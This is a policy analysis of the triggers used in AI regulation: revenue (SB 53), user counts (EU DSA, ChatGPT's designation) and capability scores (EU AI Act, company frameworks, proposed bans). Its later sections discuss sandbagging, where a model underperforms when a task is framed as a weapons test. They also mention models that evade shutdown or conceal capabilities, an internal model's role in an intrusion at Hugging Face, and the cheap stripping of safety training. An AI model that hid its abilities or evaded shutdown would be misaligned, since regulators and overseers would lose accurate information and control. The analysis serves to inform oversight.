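A revenue trigger fails most clearly when a well-funded laboratory sells nothing. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. Money from investors is not revenue, so the laboratory stays in California's lower tier. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It also doesn't have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, because only large developers must do that. State officials might hear of the model only after a critical incident or if an employee came forward.

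This result is awkward because the internal-use duty exists for models that outsiders can't see. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the duty by arguing that the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment". The affiliate rule helps if a rich company controls the laboratory, but not if the money comes from a dozen funds or a minority shareholder.

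A fast-growing company can also stay in the lower tier for a long time, because SB 53 sets the tier by revenue in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a company begins selling a model in 2026 and earns $20 million, $60 million, $110 million and $290 million in successive quarters. Its total for the year is $480 million, so it has only basic duties throughout 2027. Yet in the last quarter of 2026 it was already earning at a rate of $1.16 billion a year. If its sales then hold steady, the heavier duties begin on January 1, 2028, fifteen months after it first earned at a rate above the threshold. Cheaper models typically match the frontier in well under a year, so the company's first model could be obsolete before it has to publish a safety framework.

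A revenue total for the latest twelve months, recalculated monthly, would have moved this company to a higher tier at the start of February 2027. The calendar-year rule's one advantage over that is that a developer knows on January 1 which tier it will be in all year, so it can plan its training runs and releases around it.

Brookings reports that some observers worry companies may arrange their operations to stay below $500 million in revenue, as regulators have seen in banking and labor law. A company on course for $505 million in sales might delay a $10 million contract until January. It would be much less likely to turn away $200 million in business to avoid writing a framework and sending a report every three months, so this kind of avoidance would mostly postpone the duties by a year.

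Because the revenue threshold counts sales from the whole company, an industrial conglomerate with $40 billion in sales would enter the top tier with its first frontier model, even if it had never earned anything from AI. The business groups quoted the California Report's warning about this. But the compute threshold already excludes conglomerates that are only experimenting with AI, and one that trains a frontier model can easily afford to comply.

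The revenue tier, however, has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Suppose two laboratories have identical models and $40 million in sales each, but one is independent and the other belongs to the industrial conglomerate. Only the second has to publish a safety framework, although the two models pose the same risk.

The findings in California's SB 53 state that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from developers behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then require more legislation. But the compute threshold already exempts most companies behind the frontier. The revenue test adds lighter treatment for smaller companies at the frontier, and the findings give no reason to think that these companies' models are safer today.

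### Gross revenue or AI revenue

A legislature could avoid covering conglomerates by counting only revenue from AI. All three states and the federal draft use gross revenue instead, so companies don't have to decide which sales come from AI.

That decision is difficult when a company sells AI as part of something else. Suppose a software company has 20 million subscribers who pay $30 a month, for a total of $7.2 billion a year. It charged $27 before it added an AI assistant, and it also sells the assistant separately for $10 a month. Subscribers spend 5 percent of their time in the software using the assistant. The company could calculate its AI revenue in at least three ways:

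| Method | Calculation | AI revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 5 percent of $7.2 billion | $360 million |
| Price increase | $3 × 12 months × 20 million | $720 million |
| Separate prices | 10/37 of $7.2 billion | $1.9 billion |

The first method puts the company below a $500 million threshold and the other two put it above. Accountants normally split the price of a bundle in proportion to what each part would sell for separately, so a law could prescribe the third method. That would not work for a company that never sells its AI separately, and it would give other companies a reason to set a low price for their AI when sold separately.

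Some AI earns money without being sold. Meta has given away its Llama models and makes most of its money from advertising, which AI helps it to target. If only direct sales of AI counted, Meta could qualify as a small developer. If the law also counted advertising that AI had improved, it might include nearly all of Meta's revenue, which would be close to using gross revenue. It is similarly unclear whether to count what a cloud company earns by renting chips to other laboratories, since it can support AI development without necessarily selling a model of its own.

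Counting only AI revenue would also make the figure harder to check, because auditors approve a company's total revenue and the business segments it chooses to report, and AI need not be one of them. Gross revenue is the better choice for a law like SB 53, where the compute threshold has already excluded companies that do little AI work. Without a compute threshold, a gross revenue test would cover every large retailer and oil company that had trained a small model. The legislature would then have to count only AI revenue, despite the difficulty of separating it from other revenue, or choose another metric.

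## Number of users

Many people use chatbots without paying, so revenue can be a poor guide to how many people a product reaches. Counting users measures reach directly. The most important law that uses a user threshold is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which legislators wrote for social networks, online marketplaces and search engines shortly before ChatGPT came out.

### The 45 million threshold

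The Digital Services Act's heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the European Commission has designated them. Under the act, anyone who views or listens to something on the service counts as a user, even without registering or clicking. The monthly figure is an average over six months. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the EU's population changes by 5 percent or more.

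A designated service must assess its "systemic risks" every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, effects on elections and harm to people's mental health. The service must then reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit, publish an archive of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to its data. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

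The act's preamble justifies the threshold by arguing that a service's risks can have a disproportionate impact once it reaches a large share of the population. In its simplest form, the argument is:

Expected harm = N × p × s

The harm a service can be expected to cause in a month is its number of users, multiplied by the chance that it harms a given user that month and by the average severity of that harm. If one user in 100,000 follows dangerous medical advice from a chatbot each month, that is four or five people for a chatbot with 450,000 users and 450 people for one with 45 million. A regulator can rarely measure the chance or severity of harm in advance, but companies already track their number of users.

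Amazon challenged this reasoning in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), after the Commission designated its store. It argued before the EU's General Court that online marketplaces can't cause systemic risks because they don't form a system in the way banks do. The court replied that the DSA uses the term for risks to society as a whole, which a single service can cause if it reaches enough people. Amazon also suggested that illegal products are more common on small marketplaces because large ones have a reputation to protect. If so, p falls as N rises, and reach is a weaker proxy than the formula implies. The court did not examine the size of this effect. It found it sufficient that illegal products appear on Amazon's store and that a bigger audience means more people can buy them.

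Amazon and a German trade association wanted the EU to use qualitative criteria instead of a user threshold. The Commission had considered such criteria but concluded that it would have to investigate each service separately, which would be slower, more expensive and less predictable. Amazon replied that the extra work would be manageable because few services are large enough to matter. The General Court sided with the Commission, but it would have overturned the threshold only if the threshold was "manifestly inappropriate". The court therefore established that legislators were entitled to use reach, without deciding whether reach is the best measure.

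Services must publish their user numbers every six months. A company can't avoid designation by withholding these numbers, because the Commission may rely on any other information it has. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. If a service stays below the threshold for a full year, the Commission must end the designation, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in May 2025, according to PPC Land (2026).

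### Whether ChatGPT is a search engine

OpenAI publishes the average number of monthly EU users for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web, but not for ChatGPT as a whole. Search Engine Land reported that this figure rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page for European users, now gives a figure of 185.6 million, more than four times as many.

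| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Position under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 41.3 million | Below the threshold |
| September 30, 2025 | 120.4 million | Commission assesses whether the act applies |
| March 31, 2026 | 159.1 million | Commission designates ChatGPT on August 31, 2026 |
| September 30, 2026 | 185.6 million | Extra duties due to begin by January 2027 |

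ChatGPT search was growing so fast that it probably had more than 45 million users in March 2025, even though its six-month average was lower. The extra duties will therefore begin almost two years after it reached that size. The averaging rule and the four months' notice caused part of the delay, but most of it came from a dispute about what kind of service ChatGPT is.

The DSA covers only "intermediary services", such as those that store other people's material or help users find it. It defines a search engine as one that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits this definition fairly well when it searches the web and summarizes the results with links. But it can also answer from what the model learned in training, without consulting any website. A Commission spokesman said in October 2025 that language models needed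 case-by-case analysis, GDN Online reported. The Commission was still working on the question in late April 2026, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026).

Two analyses published that February argued for designation. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) called the case based on user numbers "unambiguous" but noted that no court had yet applied the definition of a search engine to generative AI. It recommended judging a service by what it does for users, whatever the technology behind it.

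Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) made the more detailed case in *Between search and platform*. They pointed out that the preamble to the EU's AI Act already describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results into one answer as a possible search engine. ChatGPT leaves out websites whose owners have opted out, but so does Google. They also argued that ChatGPT acts as a search engine when it answers from memory, because the model's parameters store information much as an index does. This argument is less convincing because an index records which page contains which information, and they concede that knowledge stored in a model can no longer be traced to particular sources.

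The Commission could also have classified ChatGPT as an online platform, a service that stores what users provide and makes it available to the public. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations are private, but paying users can create custom versions of ChatGPT and publish them. Lorente and Gardhouse think these custom versions make ChatGPT partly a platform, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them.

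Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have helped OpenAI. Platforms generally aren't liable for what their users post, so the label would have implied that a model's answers are somebody else's content. But a search engine is also an intermediary under the DSA, so the Commission's choice doesn't settle who is liable for what ChatGPT writes.

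The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine in its press release *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describing it as a "hybrid service" that responds to users' questions "including by searching the web".

How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is still unclear. Stan gives the example of a user who asks which candidates are running in a local election. The DSA should now cover that question, but it may not cover the conversation that follows if the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest the DSA could still cover it, because a designated company must also assess risks from "related systems" and the chat function could be one. The Commission will have to decide. If the extra duties cover only web searches, they miss the long personal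 conversations in which a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade someone or make them dependent on it.

### Who counts as a user

In its list of designated services, the Commission warns that companies report their own figures and that publishing them doesn't mean it accepts the companies' methods, according to PPC Land. An error would hardly matter for ChatGPT, which had more than three times the required number of users. But the gaming service Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day with 46.6 million users, would have been below the threshold if it had overcounted by 4 percent.

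The DSA allows the Commission to prescribe a method for counting users, but in September 2025 the fashion retailer Zalando complained to Euronews (2025) that there was still no common method and that the law therefore applied unevenly. Zalando had just lost a case over how its users were counted. It sells its own goods, which the DSA doesn't cover, alongside other sellers' goods, which it does. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando estimated from the value of sales that only about 30 million should count. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando lost because it couldn't tell which visitors had seen information from other sellers, so the Commission was allowed to count them all.

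A chatbot company, by contrast, can tell from its records when the model searched the web, so it can limit its count to people who received an answer based on a search. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, since the search tool is available to all of them and the model decides when to use it.

Suppose a rival chatbot has 60 million monthly users in the EU, 40 million of whom receive at least one search-based answer. It is above the threshold if all users count, but below it if only those who receive search-based answers count. Under the narrower method, the company could also stay below the threshold by having its model search less often, which would probably make the answers less reliable.

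Visitors who don't log in are another source of error. The act requires a company to count each person only once "where possible", even if they use several devices or websites, but it doesn't require the company to track people to do this. If people use a chatbot on 54 million devices without logging in during a month, it has about 43 million such users if the average person uses 1.25 devices, and about 49 million if the average is 1.1. Without tracking, the company has to guess which average is right.

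The DSA also lets companies exclude bots from their user counts but doesn't require it, so two services with the same human audience can report different totals. The preamble mentions automated visitors such as scrapers, which copy web pages. An AI agent that searches for its owner is harder to classify. If the company excludes the agent as a bot, it may also fail to count a person who relies on the results every day without opening the service.

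A user count can miss many people when a company supplies its model to others, because the DSA counts the users of each service separately. If a laboratory supplies one model to ten independent apps with 20 million EU users each, a fault in the model could affect up to 200 million people, although no app is near the threshold. The same rule might allow a company with 60 million users to stay below the threshold by splitting its chatbot into two products, one for work and one for home. The Commission could argue that the two products were one service, but the act, unlike California's revenue test, has no rule that adds affiliates' figures together. The Commission sometimes counts the users of only part of a service. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp on the basis of 51.7 million users of one feature, Channels.

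Users are hardest to count when a model is open-weight. One download might serve a single hobbyist or, on a company's servers, a million customers. The developer has no record of how often people use the model on their own computers. A website that offers the model as a chatbot can count its own visitors, but the developer may have no reliable total. The developer also may not run any service that the DSA could cover.

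### User thresholds in other AI rules

California also has an AI-specific law with a user threshold. The AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies that make a generative AI system with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users, if the system is publicly accessible in California. They must offer a free tool for checking whether their system produced an image, video or recording, and put a hidden marker in the content it produces. The phrase "visitors or users" includes people who don't log in. The act doesn't specify whether all 1 million must be in California.

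China's internet regulator proposed even lower numbers in December 2025, in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. Providers would have to carry out a security assessment once a service had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Launching such a service would also require an assessment, so the user thresholds would mainly add another check as it grew. A million people is less than 0.1 percent of China's population, while the DSA's threshold is 10 percent of the EU's. The low threshold makes sense because the draft is about dependence, which can harm a person however few others use the service.

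The EU's AI Act treats the number of users as evidence, not as an automatic trigger. Fortune (2023) reported that negotiators agreed in December 2023 that the Commission could consider the numbers of business and individual users when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the final act lists both criteria among several others. It presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but sets no figure for registered end-users.

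The business-user criterion helps capture models that reach people through other companies' products, which the DSA can miss. It is still a rough measure, because a company that builds the model into an app counts once, whether the app has 100 customers or 10 million. It also counts only registered users, so it leaves out anyone who downloads an open model without signing up.

### How well users track risk

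The number of users is a reasonable proxy for harms that a service does to its own users a little at a time. If a popular chatbot is slightly biased about an election or often wrong about medicine, the effect grows with its audience. Lorente and Gardhouse add that a chatbot usually gives one coherent answer, while a search engine offers several sources to compare, so chatbot users may be less likely to notice an error.

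A monthly user count ignores how intensively people use a service. If 45 million people use a chatbot for two minutes a day, they spend 1.5 million hours a day on it, the same total as 500,000 people who talk to an AI companion for three hours a day. The companion is much more likely to make someone dependent, but it falls far below the DSA threshold. A count of hours, or of people who use a service for more than an hour a day, would track dependence better, but companies would have to record more about their users to produce it.

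A developer can't know before training how popular its model will be. This matters less for the DSA than it would for a law on training, because the DSA's duties concern how a company runs an existing service. But the lag can still be long, as it was for ChatGPT, and the service may change a great deal in the meantime.

User numbers are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs only one account or one downloaded copy of the model. A larger user base may include more such people, but a capable model with 50,000 users can be far more dangerous than a weak one with 50 million.

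A model may also harm people who don't use it. For example, an AI agent that a developer is testing on the live internet might mistakenly book all of a clinic's open appointments. Patients who needed those appointments would be worse off, but they wouldn't appear in a count of the model's users.

A model that a company uses only internally has no outside users, so no user threshold, however low, would cover it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Companies also use internal models to help develop their successors, so they may rely heavily on a model long before the public can try it.

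A compute trigger can cover a model before release, which is why California can require large developers to report on the risks of internal use. It is less clear whether the AI Act covers internal models, because its duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the market. Andrš warns companies not to assume that internal models are exempt. The act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product it offers others or the use affects people's rights. The preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A regulator could therefore argue that the act covers a powerful internal model that helps to build a commercial one. The company could reply that a preamble cannot extend duties to a model it has never put on the market.

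## Capability scores

A capability score comes from giving a model tasks and grading the results, so it is more closely related to risk than compute, spending, revenue or user numbers, which a company can report without testing the model. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems is dangerous whether it cost $5 million or $500 million to develop, and whether it has 50 million users or none. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank training compute as the least accurate guide to capability but the cheapest to measure, general benchmarks as more accurate but more expensive, and tests for specific dangerous abilities as the most accurate and most expensive.

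A law could set a threshold on a general benchmark, or on an index that combines several. It could instead apply to models with a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Or it could list forbidden or worrying traits and leave an agency or court to decide whether a model has them. EU law comes closest to using a general score, AI companies base their own safety rules on dangerous abilities, and a bill in Congress uses a list of traits.

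### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The legal trigger for systemic risk in the European Union's AI Act is high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. Under Article 51, the evidence for these capabilities comes from "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

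A provider above the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. It has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk. An obvious candidate would be a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train but, because the training run went badly, is far less capable than the leading models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification. Poor test results are the natural evidence for a rebuttal, so a provider that wants to make one has a reason to want its model to score poorly.

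To designate a model below the compute threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute, cost, time or energy that training took
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
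- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach among business users and registered end-users

The annex gives these criteria no weights, and its only number is the one for business users. The Commission therefore has a lot of discretion, and a provider can't work out in advance whether it will be designated. Once designated, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. But designation lets the EU reach models that its compute threshold misses, such as Kimi K2.5, which scored far above GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute on Epoch AI's estimates.

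### Turning benchmarks into one number

Neither the act nor the annex explains how to recognize "the most advanced" models. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, asked a pool of 15 outside experts to help with this and related questions. The European Commission (2025) lists six resulting studies. One of them, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes counting users. The studies are the experts' opinions, not Commission policy.

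*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests giving each model a weighted score on a basket of benchmarks and comparing it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. It calls for benchmarks that measure general abilities and are widely accepted, public and affordable. Its rule of thumb is that a test is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

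Their worked example uses four benchmarks and more than 30 models. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GPQA-diamond of very hard science questions, MATH level 5 of difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks. The calculation first puts the four sets of scores on a common scale. It then applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this combination as general capability. It comes to:

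Score = 3.27 × G + 2.60 × M + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here G is the model's score on GPQA-diamond, M on MMLU-Pro, L on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1.

A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90. GPT-4o, the study's example of a reference model, scores 0.99, so any model with a higher score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

To spare weaker models the expense of the full basket, the study proposes testing in steps. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The next step has cutoffs of 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH level 5, and only models that pass both steps take the remaining tests. The percentages are illustrative, but they are enough to show how a developer might exploit the method. Suppose a model can really score 75, 50, 55 and 90 percent on the four benchmarks,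 and its developer wants it to stay unregulated:

| Approach | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 75% | 50% | 55% | 90% | 1.38 | Above the threshold |
| Weak programming result | 75% | 50% | 55% | 65% | 0.89 | Below the threshold |
| Weak MMLU-Pro result | 64% | 50% | 55% | 90% | 1.10 | Testing stops at the first step |

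In the last row, the formula would still put the model above the threshold, but nobody calculates the combined score because the model has already failed the cheapest test. The developer only had to lower the model's score on one benchmark by 11 points. A regulator could close this loophole by running the whole basket on a random sample of the models that are screened out early.

A more basic difficulty is that the act's definition compares each model with the current leaders. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the threshold every six months, and they accept that some models would then lose their high-impact status without having changed. This suits the aim of keeping the regulated group small much better than the aim of controlling danger, because a model that can help design a pathogen doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one. The cheaper open models that reach the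 frontier four to eight months late could also arrive just after the regulator has raised the threshold beyond them.

### Dangerous abilities in company frameworks

The leading developers already use capability thresholds in their voluntary safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all define levels of ability that require stronger security and tighter controls on release.

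These thresholds are mostly descriptions rather than scores. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with a "high" and a "critical" level for each. A model reaches the high level for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. No single benchmark corresponds to either description, so staff have to judge from test results, expert trials and simulated attacks whether a model has reached that level.

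Capability scores don't always show whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capability in one of its models.

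"Cannot rule out" is a good standard for a legislature to copy. A successful test proves that a model has an ability, but a failed one may only mean that the tester didn't find the right way to ask. If doubt counts in favor of safeguards, a developer gains nothing by testing half-heartedly. A voluntary framework is weak because the company decides what it can rule out and who makes that judgment. Bilge cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached the framework's thresholds.

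California's SB 53 gives these company thresholds a limited legal role. It requires each large frontier developer to have a safety framework explaining the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But compute and revenue determine which companies the law covers, and each covered company decides for itself which capabilities call for more care.

### A ban triggered by traits

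The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would use capability to decide whether a system may exist. It has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

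The bill also bans less advanced systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such characteristics, and having any one of them makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

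There is a reasonable legal argument for banning precursors. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* points out that a ban on whatever leads to human extinction is useless because the law has to act before the harm. It cites nuclear treaties, which succeeded by prohibiting concrete steps toward a weapon. But it argues that the thresholds must be precise, since companies will find ways around vague ones. The Sanders and Casar bill bans precursors but does not define them precisely.

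The word "greatly" leaves the bill's threshold unclear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason says people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" it, without that qualifier. The sponsors' press release asserted that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers. On that description, the bill would ban the leading models already in use, although Casar has said that it would not pause all AI systems.

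The ban on a capacity to deceive is even broader, because any chatbot that can play a liar in a story arguably has that capacity. A legislature that meant to ban a tendency to deceive users unprompted would have to say so, and testers would need a way to measure how often it happens.

Requiring only one trait also makes mistakes add up. Suppose a tester has a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding each of the six traits in a harmless model, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false finding is then:

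1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47 percent

In practice the errors would probably be related, which would lower the figure, but it would still be well above 10 percent. If a law only required a report, such an error would result in some paperwork. Under this proposal, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

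Two other proposals use fewer traits. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna plans one of them, a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Using a single trait leaves fewer ways to make a false finding, but the bill would still have to distinguish self-improvement from a laboratory's ordinary use of AI to write code.

According to FindLaw, the AI Kill Switch Act would let federal officials slow or shut down a model that evades shutdown or tries to conceal its capabilities. They could also act if the model caused at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in damage. Deaths and damage are relatively easy to measure, but only after the harm has happened. Concealment is the hardest trait on any of these lists to establish, because a model that successfully hides its capabilities looks just like a weaker model.

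### Prompts, tools and the size of the budget

A model's test score depends on how the tester runs the model. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that the best published results on MMLU-Pro mostly came from elaborate setups, in which the model is given 32 worked examples and makes eight attempts. They propose a fixed procedure in which the model writes out its reasoning, is given no examples, and takes most tests three times so that the regulator can average the results. For tasks that involve acting on a computer, the model should have at least a command line, a way to run Python code and an editing tool.

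The way a benchmark is run can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model fixed 72.7 percent of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The score rose to 80.2 percent when Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel and selected the best one. A law with a threshold of 75 percent would have covered the model only under the second procedure.

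The effect can be much larger for a task where success is easy to recognize, such as breaking into a computer. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt, it has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a more than 99 percent chance in a hundred. A tester who allowed one attempt would therefore report that the model almost always fails, even though an attacker with a modest budget could run enough attempts to almost always get a success.

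A procedure good enough to rank models may not be good enough to judge how dangerous they are. Hobbhahn and colleagues say they don't need the best possible setup because they only want to find relative differences. The ranking holds if basic tools lower every model's score by a similar amount. But a regulator worried about a cyberattack needs to know what a skilled and patient attacker could get out of the model, which is more expensive to find out and harder to standardize.

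The tester also has to distinguish what a model can do from what it refuses to do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous skills, but the refusals may not last. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. They conclude that regulators can learn little from an evaluation of an open-weight model about the modified versions that others make. A capability test should therefore use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the developer gives outside testers only the public version, refusals could account for most of a low score.

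### Scores arrive late

A developer can't measure a model's final capability score until training ends. It can test early versions during training or predict the final score from smaller models, but Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that such predictions are still unreliable. A capability trigger is therefore a poor basis for duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, because someone may steal the weights before the score triggers the duty.

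A capability score can also go out of date without any change to the model. Better tools or a new prompting method may raise the model's performance months after release. A law could require a new test after every significant update, but someone other than the developer might make the change that matters. An outside programmer who builds a better hacking tool around an open model has no duty to inform its developer or a regulator. With a compute threshold, the developer would at least know from its own records when the total had risen.

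### Leaked questions and saturated tests

Public benchmarks lose their value when their questions appear in training data, which is called contamination. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Publication is useful for a law because companies can test themselves in advance and outsiders can repeat the calculation. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks for those reasons, but they also suggest that the regulator keep some questions hidden to detect contamination and deliberate underperformance. If the hidden questions decided the outcome, a developer could no longer be sure in advance whether the law covered its model.

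Contamination usually inflates a model's score, so a trigger based on scores would cover too many models. A provider trying to rebut the EU's presumption could also dismiss a high score by arguing that its model had seen the questions in training, and the regulator would have to examine the training data or write new questions to prove otherwise.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. They would then replace it, ideally at one of the six-monthly updates. Saturation can happen quickly. They note that HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks in their worked example, may already have been saturated by May 2025, before their study came out.

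FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, was expected to remain difficult for much longer than it did. When Epoch AI released it in November 2024, the best models could solve less than 2 percent of the problems. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 94 percent by September of that year. His October 2026 review of AI forecasts found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress.

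A legislature that had relied on Todd's forecast and set its threshold at 32 percent, expecting only the leading models to reach it by the end of 2026, would have badly misjudged how many would. At 94 percent, FrontierMath is not saturated by the one-point definition unless a few faulty questions put its real ceiling below 100 percent. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling for such errors. Either way, at most six points remain to distinguish future models.

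How much saturation matters depends on the kind of threshold. A law that covers every model scoring above 50 percent on a test of dangerous skills will still cover the best models after the test saturates. It will also cover more models each year, as it should if 50 percent really marks a dangerous level of skill. The EU's definition is more vulnerable because it requires the regulator to separate the most advanced models from the rest, and a test can't do that when dozens of models score between 94 and 97 percent.

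### Models that score below their ability

A developer could deliberately lower a model's score, which researchers call sandbagging, by training the model to get certain questions wrong or giving the tester poor tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prohibit any training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations.

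A model might also perform below its ability without anyone intending it. Suppose a tester gives a model two matched sets of coding tasks and changes only the stated purpose. The model completes 20 percent of the tasks described as ordinary programming, but only 12 percent of those described as part of a weapons assessment. It doesn't openly refuse any tasks, which would have alerted the tester to a problem, and nothing in its answers shows that it is underperforming. A law with a threshold of 15 percent would cover the model based on the first score but not the second.

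In such a case, an honest developer could follow the prescribed procedure and still report a score that was too low.

Testers could give the model the same task under several descriptions and use the highest score. This helps only if at least one description doesn't lower the model's score, and it multiplies the cost of testing.

### Who runs the test, and who gains from a low score

Companies normally want high scores because customers and investors pay attention to them. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely on this incentive, since a developer that made its model look bad to escape regulation would also make it look bad to buyers. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, but much less so for dangerous abilities, because hardly any buyer chooses a chatbot for its skill at designing pathogens. A model that a company keeps for its own use has no buyers. In both cases, the developer loses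 nothing by scoring low, and a capability trigger would give it a reason to do so.

The developer could also advertise the result from its best setup and give the regulator the result from a basic one. A regulator that read the developer's announcements would notice the difference, but the developer would not have broken any rule if the law prescribed the basic setup.

People who favor capability triggers reply that someone other than the developer should run the test. Toh and Jain compare possible evaluators for their own scheme, which would sort models into tiers and limit who may use each tier. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but without independent verification. Regulators have the authority to set thresholds in law, but they tend to be slow and their thresholds tend to be coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies such as the national AI safety institutes.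 The American and British institutes have already tested the cyber skills of Chinese open-weight models, which shows that they can do such work.

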